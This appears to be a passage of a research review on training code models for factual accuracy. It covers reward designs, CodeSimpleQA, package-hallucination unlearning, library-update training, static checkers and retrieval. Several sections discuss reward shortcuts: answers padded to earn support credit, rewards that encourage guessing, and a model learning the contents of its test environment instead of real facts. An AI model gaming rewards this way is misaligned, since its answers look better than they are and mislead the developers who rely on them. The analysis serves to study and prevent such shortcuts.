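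| Reward | Answers with every sentence supported | Rubric coverage | Factual sentences per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 21.4% | 45.9% | 16.0 |
| Support only | 41.2% | 33.4% | 11.7 |
| Support, number of supported sentences and judge's preference | 30.8% | 41.8% | 19.9 |
| Rubric only | 9.7% | 54.6% | 36.0 |
| Support, rubric and judge's preference | 27.3% | 49.9% | 24.9 |

The results show each shortcut. Rewarding support alone made answers shorter and less detailed. With added credit for the number of supported sentences, the model wrote more sentences than the untrained model but covered less of what the questions asked for, which is consistent with padding. With the rubric alone, the model covered the most points but also made the most unsupported statements.

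The combined reward is a compromise, and its weights also imply a threshold for answering. Suppose the date question's rubric requires a function name and a version, with the limits before 3.11 as an optional point. The correct answer earns at least 0.9, and admitting uncertainty earns 0.5. If the rubric judge fails to detect that `parse_iso8601` is invented, an answer that uses it covers both required points and earns 0.32, before any credit for the judge's preference. Answering then has a higher expected reward than admitting uncertainty once the chance of being correct exceeds about 31 per cent, a low threshold that encourages guessing. Developers who want more caution would have to give support more weight or write the correct function name into the rubric.

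Luo and colleagues change the examples that the model imitates rather than the reward. Their method, calibration-aware generation, labels each step of a model's reasoning as reliable or unreliable according to how many of its claims a search supports. GPT-5 then rewrites the final answer to remove or soften claims based on unreliable steps. From about 5,000 such examples, the model learns to write the labels itself and adjust its answers to match. For example, if it labeled the step naming `fromisoformat()` as reliable but the step giving the version as unreliable, it could give the name and leave out the version, whereas abstaining would omit both.

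This raised the average VeriScore of Qwen3-8B from 65.6 to 69.1, and that of Llama-3.1-8B from 61.5 to 71.8. Further training to match a stronger model brought Qwen3-8B to 70.6. VeriScore supplied both the training labels and the final scores, so an independent check would be valuable. The likely shortcut for a model is to label too many claims unreliable and make the whole answer vague. VeriScore partly guards against this by giving credit for the number of correct claims, so an answer that says almost nothing scores low.

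### What code would need

All these results come from general text or mathematics. Chen and colleagues did test programming, but only to make sure that their training had not damaged it. The reward formulas could carry over to code as they stand, whereas most of the checkers could not:

| Component | Checker in these experiments | Possible checker for code |
|---|---|---|
| Three-valued reward | Comparison with a reference answer | Reference answers that specify the library version |
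| F-DPO's labels | GPT-4o-mini's judgement of a whole response | Registry lookups, type information or a test run |
| Mask-DPO's labels | A model that labels sentences in general text | Separate labels for calls, parameters and comments |
| VeriScore and the binary reward | Web pages and a model that reads them | Documentation for the version in use |
| Rubrics | Checklists written by models | Checklists that a program has compared with the library |

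The binary reward is weak against invented functions because it checks only for contradictions. Python's documentation never mentions the invented function `parse_iso8601`, so it doesn't contradict it, and a verifier that follows the rule literally would give the answer full marks. A checker for code has to treat a name's absence from a complete list of functions as proof that the function doesn't exist, which is reasonable for a library's own index but not for ten web pages.

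Fan and colleagues point out that a program can check answers in mathematics and code with little computation, while checking answers to factual questions usually takes a large model. Among programming facts, a function name is easy to look up, but a claim about what the function does with a trailing Z needs a test or a careful reading of the documentation. Instead of using a large model, Fan and colleagues count how often the two things a sentence connects appear near each other in Wikipedia, which takes less computation. In a sample of 700 sentences, 24 per cent of those with a count of zero were correct, compared with 81 per cent of those with a count of 20 or more. A similar count over public code would probably flag `parse_iso8601`, but it would also penalise true statements about a function released last month.

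The penalty for a wrong answer could also vary with the kind of mistake. A call to a missing function fails the first time it runs, so a threshold of 50 per cent might be acceptable. An invented package name can lead someone to install malware, which could justify a threshold of 90 per cent or more. Kalai and colleagues consider it impractical to match penalties to real harms across every use of a general model. This may be easier for code, because a program can tell a package name from a function call before it assigns the reward.

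## Can this training make a code model answer programming questions correctly?

This training can help, but the gains so far are modest. On CodeSimpleQA, a test built by Yang and colleagues, their training raised a 32-billion-parameter code model's score from 33.9 to 42.3 in English and from 40.0 to 45.2 in Chinese. The trained model probably still gets more than half the questions wrong. Looking up documentation worked much better in the one comparison they ran.

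Developers ask models a lot of factual questions. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *From Conversation to Evaluation*, sorted software-related conversations from WildChat, a collection of a million exchanges with ChatGPT. Users wanted information in 39.6 per cent of these conversations and code in 32.3 per cent. Nearly three-quarters of the requests for information were not about a particular piece of code.

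### The test

CodeSimpleQA has 1,498 short questions, 782 in English and 716 in Chinese, across 21 fields such as databases, web technologies and bioinformatics. Annotators took factual statements from sources including Python's documentation, GitHub, Stack Overflow and Chinese developer forums, and rewrote them as questions. One example question in the project's instructions is which built-in Python function returns a variable's type (the answer is `type()`).

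Each question should have one undisputed answer that will not change. The date-parsing question would fail this rule because it has two defensible version numbers, while "In which Python version did `datetime.fromisoformat()` first appear?" would pass. The rule makes grading much easier, but it excludes facts that depend on conditions. When Zhang and colleagues checked 1,000 real knowledge conversations against similar rules, only about 17 per cent were suitable for a test.

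A judge model compares each response with the reference answer and gives it one of three labels. A response is correct if it contains the whole reference answer and nothing that contradicts it. It is incorrect if it contradicts the reference at any point, even if it corrects itself later. Any other response counts as not attempted, including a vague one that omits the key fact.

The main score, the F-score, combines the share of all questions that the model gets right with the share it gets right among those it attempts. It is the harmonic mean of the two, an average that stays close to the lower number. If *c* is the share of questions answered correctly and *w* the share answered wrongly, it simplifies to

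$$F = \frac{2c}{1 + c + w}$$

Suppose a model gets 40 of 100 questions right and 50 wrong, and leaves 10 unanswered. Its F-score is 0.8/1.9, or 42.1 per cent. If it also leaves unanswered 20 of the questions it got wrong, it still has 40 right answers, but its F-score rises to 0.8/1.7, or 47.1 per cent.

The F-score therefore gives only a little credit for abstaining. A guess raises the score on average whenever its chance of being right is more than half the current F-score. For the model with 42.1 per cent, this threshold is about 21 per cent, well below the 50 per cent threshold of a reward that counts a wrong answer as −1 and an abstention as 0.

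### Sixty-seven million questions and answers

Yang and colleagues built their training set from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. A text classifier picked out pages about code, and further filters favoured official documentation, established technical blogs and reputable tutorials. A language model also rated the pages for technical depth and clarity. The researchers then grouped pages on similar subjects, such as debugging techniques, and sampled evenly from the groups so that the most common subjects would not dominate.

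Another model, DeepSeek-V3.1, wrote a question and a short answer from each sampled page. A judge model compared the answer with the page, and the researchers kept the pair only if the judge labelled it correct. This left 66.9 million pairs, 53.6 million in English and 13.4 million in Chinese.

The judge can check only whether an answer agrees with its page. If an old page warns that `fromisoformat()` cannot read a string ending in Z, a pair that repeats this outdated warning will pass. There are too many pairs to review by hand, and the paper doesn't estimate how many are wrong. An error rate of 1 per cent would mean about 670,000 false answers in the training data.

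The researchers used these pairs for supervised fine-tuning of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open code model from Alibaba. Each question came with an instruction to answer in no more than 64 words. They did not select pairs based on whether the model could already answer the questions, so many of the facts were presumably unfamiliar to it. Gekhman and colleagues linked fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts to hallucination.

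### One step of GRPO

After SFT, the researchers trained the model with GRPO, sampling eight responses to each question. A judge gave a response a reward of 1 if it matched the reference answer and 0 if it did not. For the question about when `fromisoformat()` first appeared, a group might look like this:

| Response | Number of responses | Reward | Weight in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 3.7 | 2 | 1 | +1.73 |
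| A wrong version | 5 | 0 | −0.58 |
| "I don't know" | 1 | 0 | −0.58 |

Two of the eight responses are again correct, so the weights are the same as in the earlier GRPO example. Training makes "I don't know" and a false version number less likely, with the same weight on each.

The weight applies to every token (a word or piece of a word) in the response. GRPO multiplies it by the ratio of the token's new probability to its old one, and limits the gain from changing that ratio in one step. With a common limit of 20 per cent, raising the probability of a token in a correct response by more than a fifth brings no further gain.

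The formula also averages over the tokens in each response, so each token in a short response gets a stronger push than each token in a long one with the same weight. If "I don't know" takes five tokens and a wrong answer with an explanation takes 40, each token in the admission gets eight times the push. This may penalize brief admissions more than wrong answers, even though their weights are equal.

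The weights also depend on how often the model is right. If seven responses are correct and the eighth admits ignorance, the eighth gets a weight of −2.65. If none are correct, all eight weights are zero. The training therefore discourages the model from admitting ignorance on questions it can sometimes answer, but does not encourage it to do so on questions it never gets right.

### How much did the scores improve?

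These are the F-scores that Yang and colleagues report, with three other models for comparison:

| Model | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, before training | 33.9 | 40.0 |
| The same model after SFT | 39.2 | 42.3 |
| The same model after SFT and GRPO | 42.3 | 45.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, which wrote the training pairs | 40.5 | 49.8 |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 42.6 | 47.7 |
| GPT-5 | 62.9 | 67.2 |

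In English, the trained model nearly matched a code model 15 times its size. It also scored slightly higher than DeepSeek-V3.1, which wrote its training answers. This is possible because DeepSeek-V3.1 had the source pages when it wrote those answers but had to answer the test from memory. In Chinese, the trained model still scored lower than both. About four-fifths of the training pairs were in English, which may be why the English score improved more.

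The training added 8.4 points to the model's English score, about as much as making the model five or six times larger. Without this training, the English scores of the Qwen2.5-Coder models rise from 13.5 at half a billion parameters to 33.9 at 32 billion, or about 3.4 points each time the size doubles. In Chinese, a doubling adds about 4.5 points, and the training added little more than that.

GRPO added 3.1 points in English and 2.9 in Chinese, although it supplies no facts beyond those already in the model's own responses. More than a third of the total English gain and over half of the total Chinese gain therefore came from changing which of its possible answers the model gives. Yang and colleagues also found that models were much more likely to produce a right answer when given 10 or 20 tries. This suggests that models can often produce the right answer but don't give it first, though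 some of the later successes are probably lucky guesses, especially on questions about version numbers.

GPT-5 remained about 20 points ahead in both languages. The training closed 29 per cent of the original gap in English and 19 per cent in Chinese. All these models are from 2025 or earlier, and nobody seems to have published CodeSimpleQA scores for newer ones.

### Did the model make fewer false statements?

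A higher F-score can come from more right answers, fewer wrong ones or both. The published results do not show how often the trained model answered correctly, answered wrongly or abstained, so it isn't certain that it made fewer false statements.

The English score could have risen 8.4 points, from 33.9 to 42.3, without any drop in false answers. Suppose the original model left 10 per cent of the questions unanswered and the trained model attempted them all. The original model would then have got about 32 per cent right and 58 per cent wrong. The trained model would have got 42 per cent right and still 58 per cent wrong, because all the new right answers would have replaced abstentions.

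The original model probably did not abstain that often. On the harder half of SimpleDevQA, Zhang and colleagues' test, it left only 1.4 per cent of questions unanswered. If it abstained at the same rate on CodeSimpleQA, it would have got about 65 per cent of the English questions wrong, compared with at most 58 per cent for the trained model. The training most likely reduced false answers but still left the majority of answers false.

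SFT taught the model to answer briefly, which could also account for part of the improvement. A response counts as incorrect if anything in it contradicts the reference, so a long explanation is more likely to be marked incorrect than a bare version number. Training another copy on equally short answers to unrelated questions would show how much brevity contributes, but the paper does not include this comparison.

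### How reliable is the test?

The paper gives two sizes for the test. The introduction gives 1,498 questions, which matches the total across the 21 fields, but another passage gives 1,478, with 20 fewer in English. Both numbers are hard to reconcile with the description of the human review. Annotators collected about 1,500 statements and turned 680 into questions, and senior engineers approved 312 of these "to form CodeSimpleQA". If the test has about 1,500 questions, most of them must have come from somewhere else, and it isn't clear who checked them.

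With roughly 750 questions per language, chance alone could move a score near 40 by about 3.5 points in either direction. The English gain of 8.4 points is too large to be explained by chance, but the 2.3-point Chinese gain from SFT could easily be.

The results for individual fields are much less reliable. Theory of computation has only 11 questions across English and Chinese. In English, the small Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B scored 100 in this field and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0. GPT-5-mini scored 100 in English and 0 in Chinese. These are too few questions to support Yang and colleagues' conclusion that models struggle with specialised subjects such as this one. The results are more informative for the two largest fields, where the trained model's English scores rose by 11.1 points (web technologies) and 9.0 points (programming languages).

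The test and the training pairs also draw on similar websites. Some overlap in facts is intended, since a model has to read when `fromisoformat()` was added in order to learn it. But if the training set contains the test questions or close copies of them, the score partly measures memorised wording. The paper doesn't describe any step for removing such questions.

A model grades the answers, but the paper does not name it or report how often it agrees with people. Zhang and colleagues found that their judge, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with human graders on 91 per cent of answers. The remaining disagreement does not necessarily distort a comparison between two models, because the judge may make the same mistakes on both. The risk of distortion is greater when a model has trained on a judge's verdicts, since it may have learned to write answers that this kind of judge wrongly accepts. Having people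 grade a sample of the answers would show whether this has happened.

### Looking up the answer

Yang and colleagues compared their trained model with retrieval on 100 questions from before 2024 and 100 from after it:

| Method | Older questions | Newer questions |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | 71 | 68 |
| The trained model, from memory | 42 | 24 |

Retrieval scored 29 points higher than the trained model even on the older questions, so these figures do not support the paper's introduction, which claims that SFT performs better than retrieval on stable concepts. The gap was wider on newer material because the trained model's score fell by 18 points, too large a drop to be chance, while retrieval's score barely changed.

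The drop makes sense, since a model's built-in knowledge ends with its training data, while a search can find last month's release notes. But the paper does not specify which model used retrieval or which documents it could search. A stronger model would have had an advantage regardless of retrieval, as would a model that could search the pages the test questions were based on.

In a second test, Zhang and colleagues let models search the web with Google before answering SimpleDevQA questions. Every model improved, by 13.2 per cent on average. Retrieval narrowed Qwen2.5-7B's gap behind GPT-3.5-Turbo from 23.2 points to 3.7. This test probably overstates the benefit of retrieval too, because the researchers had used Google to find the pages from which they wrote the questions, so the models could easily find the same pages.

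Despite these reservations, retrieval looks like the better first choice for a developer who needs a specific fact, especially a recent one. Yang and colleagues note that answering from memory is faster and doesn't depend on the quality of a document collection. They suggest using training for core knowledge and retrieval for recent changes. That is sensible, but they did not test the trained model with retrieval, so they don't show whether the training still helps when the model can look up the answer. It might, for example by helping the model search for the right function name or identify outdated pages.

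### Other tests and newer models

SimpleDevQA has 5,529 questions in English, Chinese and Russian, more than half of them about APIs and frameworks. On the harder half, o3-mini had the best F-score at 71.9, followed by DeepSeek-R1 at 70.0. The base model that Yang and colleagues trained scored 57.8, the same as the 7-billion-parameter model in its family.

Oddly, GPT-3.5-Turbo scored 68.2, while the much newer GPT-4o scored 62.2. One reason may be that Zhang and colleagues selected the harder questions by removing every question that GPT-4o and three other models all answered correctly. This left a set with a higher share of GPT-4o's mistakes. GPT-3.5-Turbo was not one of the four, so the selection did not disadvantage it in the same way. These scores are therefore a poor guide to which model knows most about programming.

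The most recent results come from a broader test, *AA-Omniscience*, which Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) wrote for Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. It has 6,000 questions on six subjects, including software engineering. The models have to answer from memory, with a prompt stating that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer. One question asks which version of NumPy first allowed a particular function to accept an empty list. The answer is 1.5.0, and "1.5" is incorrect under the grading instructions.

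The main score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Abstentions and partly correct answers add nothing. In the earlier example, the model with 40 right answers and 50 wrong ones would score −10, and replacing 20 wrong answers with abstentions would raise its score to +10. The same change moves the F-score by only five points. A model that never answered would score 0, which would have placed it fourth among the 36 models in the first results. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, but no model came close to abstaining on everything.

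In November 2025, the best score was 4.8. A year later, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* lists Gemini 4 Carbon first with 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. The new version has 3,000 questions and leaves out some that had become too easy. Most models score lower on it than on the old version, so the rise from 4.8 to 54 probably understates the improvement.

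The published scores imply roughly these answers from each model:

| Model and date of results | Right | Wrong | Partly right or unanswered |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high), November 2025 | 39% | 49% | 12% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus, November 2025 | 36% | 31% | 33% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, November 2026 | 68% | 22% | 10% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, November 2026 | 59% | 5% | 37% |

(The last row adds up to 101 because of rounding.) Fable gives more correct answers than Carbon, but also about four times as many wrong ones, so Carbon scores higher. Both improve on GPT-5's results from the year before. A developer who can easily check an answer might prefer Fable, while one who will act on it without checking should probably prefer Carbon.

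These results cover all six subjects, from law to health, so they do not show how well the models do on software questions. Artificial Analysis charts its software results by programming language, but only as relative scores. Aigazine, a news site, reported some actual scores in early 2026. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 56 on Python questions, compared with 34 for Gemini 3 Pro Preview and 29 for GPT-5.2. On JavaScript, Gemini 3 Pro Preview led with 56, and Claude Opus 4.5 had 50. These secondhand figures are best treated as a sign that a model's performance can vary considerably between languages.

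The recent gains also can't be attributed to factuality-aware alignment in particular, because larger models, better training data and rewards for abstaining could all have contributed, and the benchmark does not separate their effects. The gains show that a model can have much more knowledge than GPT-5 had in 2025 and still leave many questions unanswered. The 0-or-1 reward in CodeSimpleQA does not encourage a model to abstain.

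The CodeSimpleQA paper also does not test whether the training affects the programs a model writes, a gap acknowledged in its limitations section. Training on tens of millions of short answers could in principle have made the model worse at writing long programs. Zhang and colleagues found that models with better scores on HumanEval, a set of small programming tasks, also tend to answer more knowledge questions correctly. But Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved nearly 80 per cent of the programming tasks and had an F-score of only about 45 on the questions, so a model can be much better at one than the other.

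## Does it also make generated code more reliable?

A model that answers more programming questions correctly may still write the same faulty programs. The hope that factuality training will improve code rests on two separate claims. The first is that a model trained on programming facts writes better code. Neither Yang and colleagues nor the most closely related studies provide direct evidence for this. Yang and colleagues did not test their trained model's programs, and none of the other studies trained a model on factual questions and then measured its code.

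The second claim is that models can be trained on the results of automatically checking facts in generated code, such as package and function names. This claim has better support than the first. The training clearly works for package names in small models, but the one study that also checked imports in generated code found a much smaller improvement in those imports.

### What passing the tests leaves out

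A test-based reward already penalises a call to a missing function, but only if the test reaches the call, because Python looks up a function's name only when it runs that line. For example:

```python
from datetime import datetime

def parse_timestamp(text):
    if text.endswith("Z"):
        return datetime.parse_iso8601(text)
    return datetime.fromisoformat(text)
```

A test with the string 2024-01-01T02:32:21 never reaches the call to the invented `parse_iso8601`, so this program gets the full reward. A correct program would get the same reward, and GRPO would not reinforce it any more strongly.

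| Error | Effect on a test-based reward | Check that could catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Missing function on a line that runs | Reward of 0 | The test itself |
| Missing function in a branch that no test reaches | None | Library source or type information |
| Deprecated call that still works | None | Documentation, or a run that treats warnings as errors |
| Invented package in the installation instructions | None | Package registry |
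| False comment | None | Documentation, or a test of the claim |

Python deprecated `datetime.utcnow()` in version 3.12, but the call still works. A program that uses it can pass every test, and training that rewards passing tests will then make the outdated call more likely.

A test environment contains a fixed set of packages, so importing a real package outside that set causes the same error as importing an invented one. A model trained on test results could learn which packages the environment contains without learning which others exist. More tests would reach more branches, but they would not solve this problem or correct false code comments.

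### Training on package names

*LLM Ghostbusters* (Spracklen, Koushanfar and colleagues, 2026) uses a registry look-up, which can separate real packages from invented ones, as a training signal. Its method, adaptive unlearning, has the model write code and then list the packages the code needs. A program looks up each name in a saved copy of the PyPI index. Training raises the probability of the real names and lowers that of the invented ones, while a third term in the training objective keeps the rest of the text close to what the model would have written anyway. In an early version without this term, the model's coding ability deteriorated badly.

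The model also rewords each prompt once it stops inventing package names in response, or after five rounds of training on that prompt. Without this rewording, more than 10 per cent of packages were still invented after training, compared with about 4 per cent when the model reworded each prompt six times.

The researchers tested two DeepSeek-Coder models. The coding score is the average across four benchmarks of short Python tasks. Gradient ascent is a simpler method that only makes invented names less likely.

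| Model | Training | Invented packages | Coding score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | None | 21.2% | 67.0 |
| | Gradient ascent | 7.2% | 67.0 |
| | Adaptive unlearning | 2.6% | 68.6 |
| 16 billion parameters | None | 27.8% | 77.4 |
| | Gradient ascent | 13.8% | 77.4 |
| | Adaptive unlearning | 6.1% | 73.2 |

General coding ability rose slightly in the smaller model and fell by 4.2 points in the larger one. Spracklen and colleagues suggest that the larger model's score fell because it uses only about 2.4 billion of its parameters for each token, but they did not test this. The rise in the smaller model doesn't support the first claim, because short benchmark tasks of this kind rarely need outside packages.

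The drop in invented names is large, but the test was fairly easy. The 40 test prompts were rewordings of the 20 training prompts, which the researchers had chosen because they produced many invented names. The rates also come from questions about which packages the code required and which would be useful, so they don't measure how often the code itself imported something that doesn't exist.

*Mitigating Package Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Model Editing* did measure this. Its method, BOUND, finds the five parts of a network that most affect the choice between real and invented names, then trains a small add-on for each. The training data comes from only 50 prompts that ask for package recommendations. The researchers edited three models with 6.7 to 8 billion parameters and tested them on new prompts, all of which had led the unedited model to invent packages more than half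 the time. These are the average shares of packages that did not exist:

| Task | Before editing | After editing |
|---|---|---|
| Recommend packages | 44.2% | 15.3% |
| Write installation commands | 33.4% | 22.0% |
| Write code | 26.2% | 22.8% |

The improvement shrank from 65 per cent on the training task to 13 per cent in generated code. This is the closest available evidence on the first claim, and it suggests that a model can get better at naming real packages when asked without getting much better at importing them, possibly because code refers to packages indirectly, through module names. General coding ability hardly changed. On HumanEval, two models solved about 1.4 percentage points fewer tasks on the first attempt and the third solved 0.6 points more.

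A low error rate can be misleading. In the same experiments, ordinary fine-tuning of the whole Llama model on the 50 prompts reduced the invented packages in its code to zero, but the share of its programs that used any real package fell from 69 per cent to almost nothing. BOUND avoids this by also rewarding real names.

Both methods depend on the registry, so a package name that an attacker has already registered counts as real. Spracklen and colleagues warn that training would then make the model recommend it more often, and advise using a saved copy of the registry that someone has audited for such packages. BOUND partly guards against this by counting a package as real only if it had a release before the model's training data ended.

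### Teaching a model an unfamiliar library

A model has to choose a package that exists and then call its functions correctly. *To See is Not to Master* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied the second step for private libraries, which companies write for their own use and rarely appear in public training text. The study used two recent public libraries, ndonnx and numba-cuda, as stand-ins that the tested models were unlikely to have seen.

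Their method, PriCoder, has the model write its own training examples. The model starts from the descriptions of a few functions, creates a task and writes a solution, and later combines earlier tasks into harder ones. A program discards any solution that doesn't parse or that fails tests the model wrote. A model then checks whether the task is realistic and the solution fits it. The researchers fine-tuned three models with 6.7 to 8 billion parameters on 20,000 examples for ndonnx and 6,000 for numba-cuda.

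They compared this with putting the exact description of every required function in the prompt, which is better than any real search could do. The table gives averages for the three models. "Solved" is the share of tasks in which a single attempt passed all the tests, and "missing" is the share of library calls that named a function the library doesn't have.

| Help for the model | ndonnx: solved | ndonnx: missing | numba-cuda: solved | numba-cuda: missing |
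|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.9% | 26.3% | 11.6% | 8.3% |
| Exact documentation | 40.3% | 1.6% | 18.7% | 2.4% |
| Training | 42.8% | 4.3% | 27.8% | 3.2% |
| Both | 49.5% | Not reported | 31.5% | Not reported |

Putting documentation in the prompt removed more of the invented calls than training did, partly because the prompt said that the listed functions were the only ones the task required. But the trained models solved more tasks, especially with numba-cuda. Models sometimes made the wrong call even with the right description in the prompt. One model was given the description of a function that takes a condition and two alternatives, but passed it only the condition.

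These results come close to supporting the first claim, but the models learned from working programs instead of statements of fact. Training on questions such as "How many arguments does this function take?" might help much less. The results support the second claim more directly. When Zhang and colleagues skipped the checks on the training examples, the share of tasks one model solved dropped by 4 percentage points for ndonnx and 7 points for numba-cuda. But the checks included tests and a model's judgement, so we can't attribute the drop to factual errors alone.

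The loss of general ability was usually small. Across the three models and two libraries, the share of HumanEval tasks solved on the first attempt changed by between −6.1 and +0.4 points. On MBPP, another set of short Python tasks, it fell in every case, by 0.8 to 6.4 points.

### Teaching a model to follow an update

A fact that a model learns about a library in training can go out of date with the library's next release. *ReCode* (Wu, Yao and colleagues, 2025) therefore trained models to use a description of the change when the prompt includes one. GPT-4 wrote about 2,000 pairs of programs based on the release notes of popular data science libraries, with one program for the old version and one for the new, and human experts checked them. During training, the model is given the old program and a note about the change, and has to write the new program.

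The researchers decided against a test-based reward because the goal was to move working code to a new version. They compared the model's program with the reference program instead. If *s* is the similarity of the two texts, from 0 to 1, the reward is

$$3.5\,s - 1.5$$

for a program that parses, and −2 for one that doesn't. A separate reward of 1 or −1 depends on whether the response has the required format.

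A program that is 90 per cent similar to the reference earns 1.65 of a possible 2, so GRPO can learn even when no sample matches exactly. Success on the final test rose by 7.4 points with the similarity reward and by 1.1 points with a reward for exact matches only. But similarity is a crude measure of factuality. A long program with one invented function name can score almost full marks, while a correct program written differently may score badly.

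The final test, CodeUpdateArena, consists of programming tasks that depend on changes to 54 functions. Another model generated the changes, so they could not have been in any tested model's training data. Every prompt included the relevant update note. DAPO is a modified version of GRPO, and HumanEval+ is a stricter version of HumanEval.

| Model | Training | CodeUpdateArena | HumanEval+ |
|---|---|---|---|
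| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | None | 67.3 | 84.1 |
| | SFT | 69.4 | 70.2 |
| | ReCode with GRPO | 74.6 | 82.3 |
| | ReCode with DAPO | 78.7 | 81.7 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-7B | None | 59.1 | 71.3 |
| | SFT | 53.4 | 64.0 |
| | ReCode with GRPO | 63.6 | 67.7 |
| | ReCode with DAPO | 63.6 | 68.9 |

Reinforcement learning improved both models but lowered their general coding scores by 1.8 to 3.6 points. SFT on the same examples lowered those scores by 7 to 14 points and made DeepSeek-Coder worse even at following updates. With DAPO, the Qwen model beat the 75.7 scored by a 32-billion-parameter model from the same family that had not received this training.

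This is good evidence that training can help a model use facts it is given. It doesn't show that the model remembers more of them, since the update note was in the prompt throughout.

### Could a static checker supply the reward?

Static analysis examines a program without running it, so it could detect the call to `parse_iso8601` in a branch that no test reaches. Miranda-Pena and colleagues ran two common Python checkers, Mypy and Pyright, and a checker of their own on programs from six models. The tools flagged between 14 and 85 per cent of the programs with library hallucinations, depending on the model and the set of tasks.

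A flag doesn't always mean the tool found the hallucination. The researchers examined 600 failures by hand, 200 from each of three sets of tasks. On the set where Mypy and Pyright did best, at least one of them flagged 57 per cent of the cases, but they identified the actual mistake in only 38 per cent. On the other two sets they identified it in 4 and 10 per cent. The researchers estimated that a better static tool could catch at most 48.5 to 77 per cent of cases.

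Some errors depend on data that the tool can't access, such as a table column that mixes numbers and text. Others pass because a library's type information is incomplete. NumPy's `random.choice`, for example, needs a one-dimensional list, but its type information doesn't record this, so the checkers accept a list of pairs. Tools could probably catch a larger share of plainly invented names. Many of the cases that no tool could catch came from ambiguous requests or faulty tests.

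False alarms are a bigger obstacle to using these tools for rewards. On one set, only 28 per cent of the GPT-3.5 programs that Pyright flagged had an error when they ran. On another set, the figure for a small open model was 95 per cent. A reward that subtracted points for every warning would often penalise working code and could teach a model to write whatever code the checker can analyse best. Counting only reports of a missing module or function would be safer if the checker has complete information about the library.

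Code that runs can also be wrong. When Miranda-Pena and colleagues had another model, o3-mini, use Pyright's warnings to repair GPT-4's failed programs, the share of all programs that ran rose from 76.8 to 82.1 per cent, but the share that passed their tests rose only from 47.7 to 48.7 per cent.

Even so, a static checker can work as a reward. In *Beyond Execution*, Ouyang, Qian and colleagues (2026) trained DiffuCoder, a model that refines a whole program in steps, using scores from the checker Pylint as the reward. It solved 67.1 per cent of HumanEval tasks, compared with 53.9 per cent after training with a test-based reward. On LiveCodeBench, a harder benchmark, the difference was only 0.6 points. The test-based reward worked badly because nearly all of the model's early programs failed, which left it with almost nothing to learn from. Pylint also scores style and unused code, and these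 benchmarks mostly don't test knowledge of libraries, so the result is little evidence about invented functions.

### What tools can do without training

A developer can also leave the model as it is and give it better tools:

| Tool | What it provides | What it leaves to the model |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation in the prompt | Current names, parameters and limits | Choosing and combining the functions correctly |
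| Registry look-up | Whether a package exists | Finding a suitable package if it doesn't |
| Compilation or a type check | Many missing names and wrong arguments | Correcting them without changing what the program should do |

Majdoub, Hamid and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Library-Related Issues in LLM-Generated Code*, combined several of these. They first examined 100 generated programs that used fast-changing frameworks such as LangChain, which developers use to build applications with language models, and found import errors in 84. Only 12 per cent of the errors were invented imports. The most common error, at 41 per cent, was importing a real component from the wrong part of a library, often because the library had moved it.

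Their system works out which libraries a task needs, fetches the current documentation, writes the program and checks it, sending any compilation errors back to the model for correction. On 300 tasks, it reduced library errors by 38 to 55 per cent across five models, so around half remained, and it raised correctness by up to 16 per cent. It did this without changing the models' weights, and it helped GPT-5, which is much stronger than any model in the training experiments above.

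The gains depend on finding the right documentation. Retrieval easily beat the trained model on short programming questions, but a program may need several functions that are not named in the request. In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, three search methods found only 4 to 23 per cent of the required functions. With the simplest method, success rates were about the same as without any documentation.

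A registry look-up shows definitively whether a package is listed, but it doesn't provide a replacement for an invented one. The BOUND researchers tested a loop that rejected invented packages and asked the model to try again, up to five times. On average, the share of answers containing an invented package fell only from 85 to 60 per cent, because the models kept inventing new names. Editing reduced it to 20.5 per cent, though the comparison favours BOUND because it used the same prompts as the editing. A stricter tool could block every invented name by refusing to install anything the registry doesn't list, but the program would still lack a package it needs.

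Another method is to prevent a model from writing invalid names. Miranda-Pena and colleagues restricted three small models to library calls that matched the documentation. Invented features became rarer in six of nine comparisons, but the share of correct programs also fell in six of the nine. The restriction raised the average response time from 22 seconds to 35.

### When a model still needs to know

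A model does not need to be trained on a fact that it can look up with a tool, if the tool is available at the right moment, covers the whole library and uses few resources. For example, a coding agent, a model that can run commands as it works, can instantly check whether a function exists in an installed library, and the answer will match the installed version. Training a model to remember which version introduced each function makes little sense in that setting.

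Training still helps when no tool is running, for instance when a user copies a command from a chat window. Spracklen and colleagues note that filtering package names requires registry access and delays every answer, whereas a trained model avoids both. Training can also help if someone later registers an invented name, because a model trained to avoid that name is less likely to suggest it. The two approaches work well together, since even the best trained model above still invented 2.6 per cent of its packages.

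Models also need to search selectively. Zhang and colleagues left their search tools on while models solved HumanEval tasks that needed neither of the libraries the tools covered. The share of tasks solved on the first attempt fell by 10 to 32 percentage points. When one task asked for a check that all the keys in a dictionary were in the same letter case, the search returned functions for programming graphics processors, and the model wrote a graphics program that failed every test.

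None of these experiments trained a model to decide when to search, but the earlier reward arithmetic suggests how it could work. Suppose the model has a chance *p* of being right from memory and a chance *q* of being right after a search. A right answer earns 1, a wrong one costs λ, and each search costs *c*. Answering from memory then has the higher average reward only if

$$p > q - \frac{c}{1+\lambda}$$

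If a search leads to the right answer 95 per cent of the time and reduces the reward by 0.1, with λ at 1, the model should rely on memory only when it is more than 90 per cent likely to be right. If searches succeed only half the time, the threshold falls to 45 per cent. With the 95 per cent success rate, the threshold is still 85 per cent when λ is 0. The 0-or-1 reward that encourages guessing on CodeSimpleQA could therefore encourage a model to check the documentation, as long as the model had a good search tool during training and lost a little reward each time it used it.

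## Does it cover what a coding agent says about its own work?

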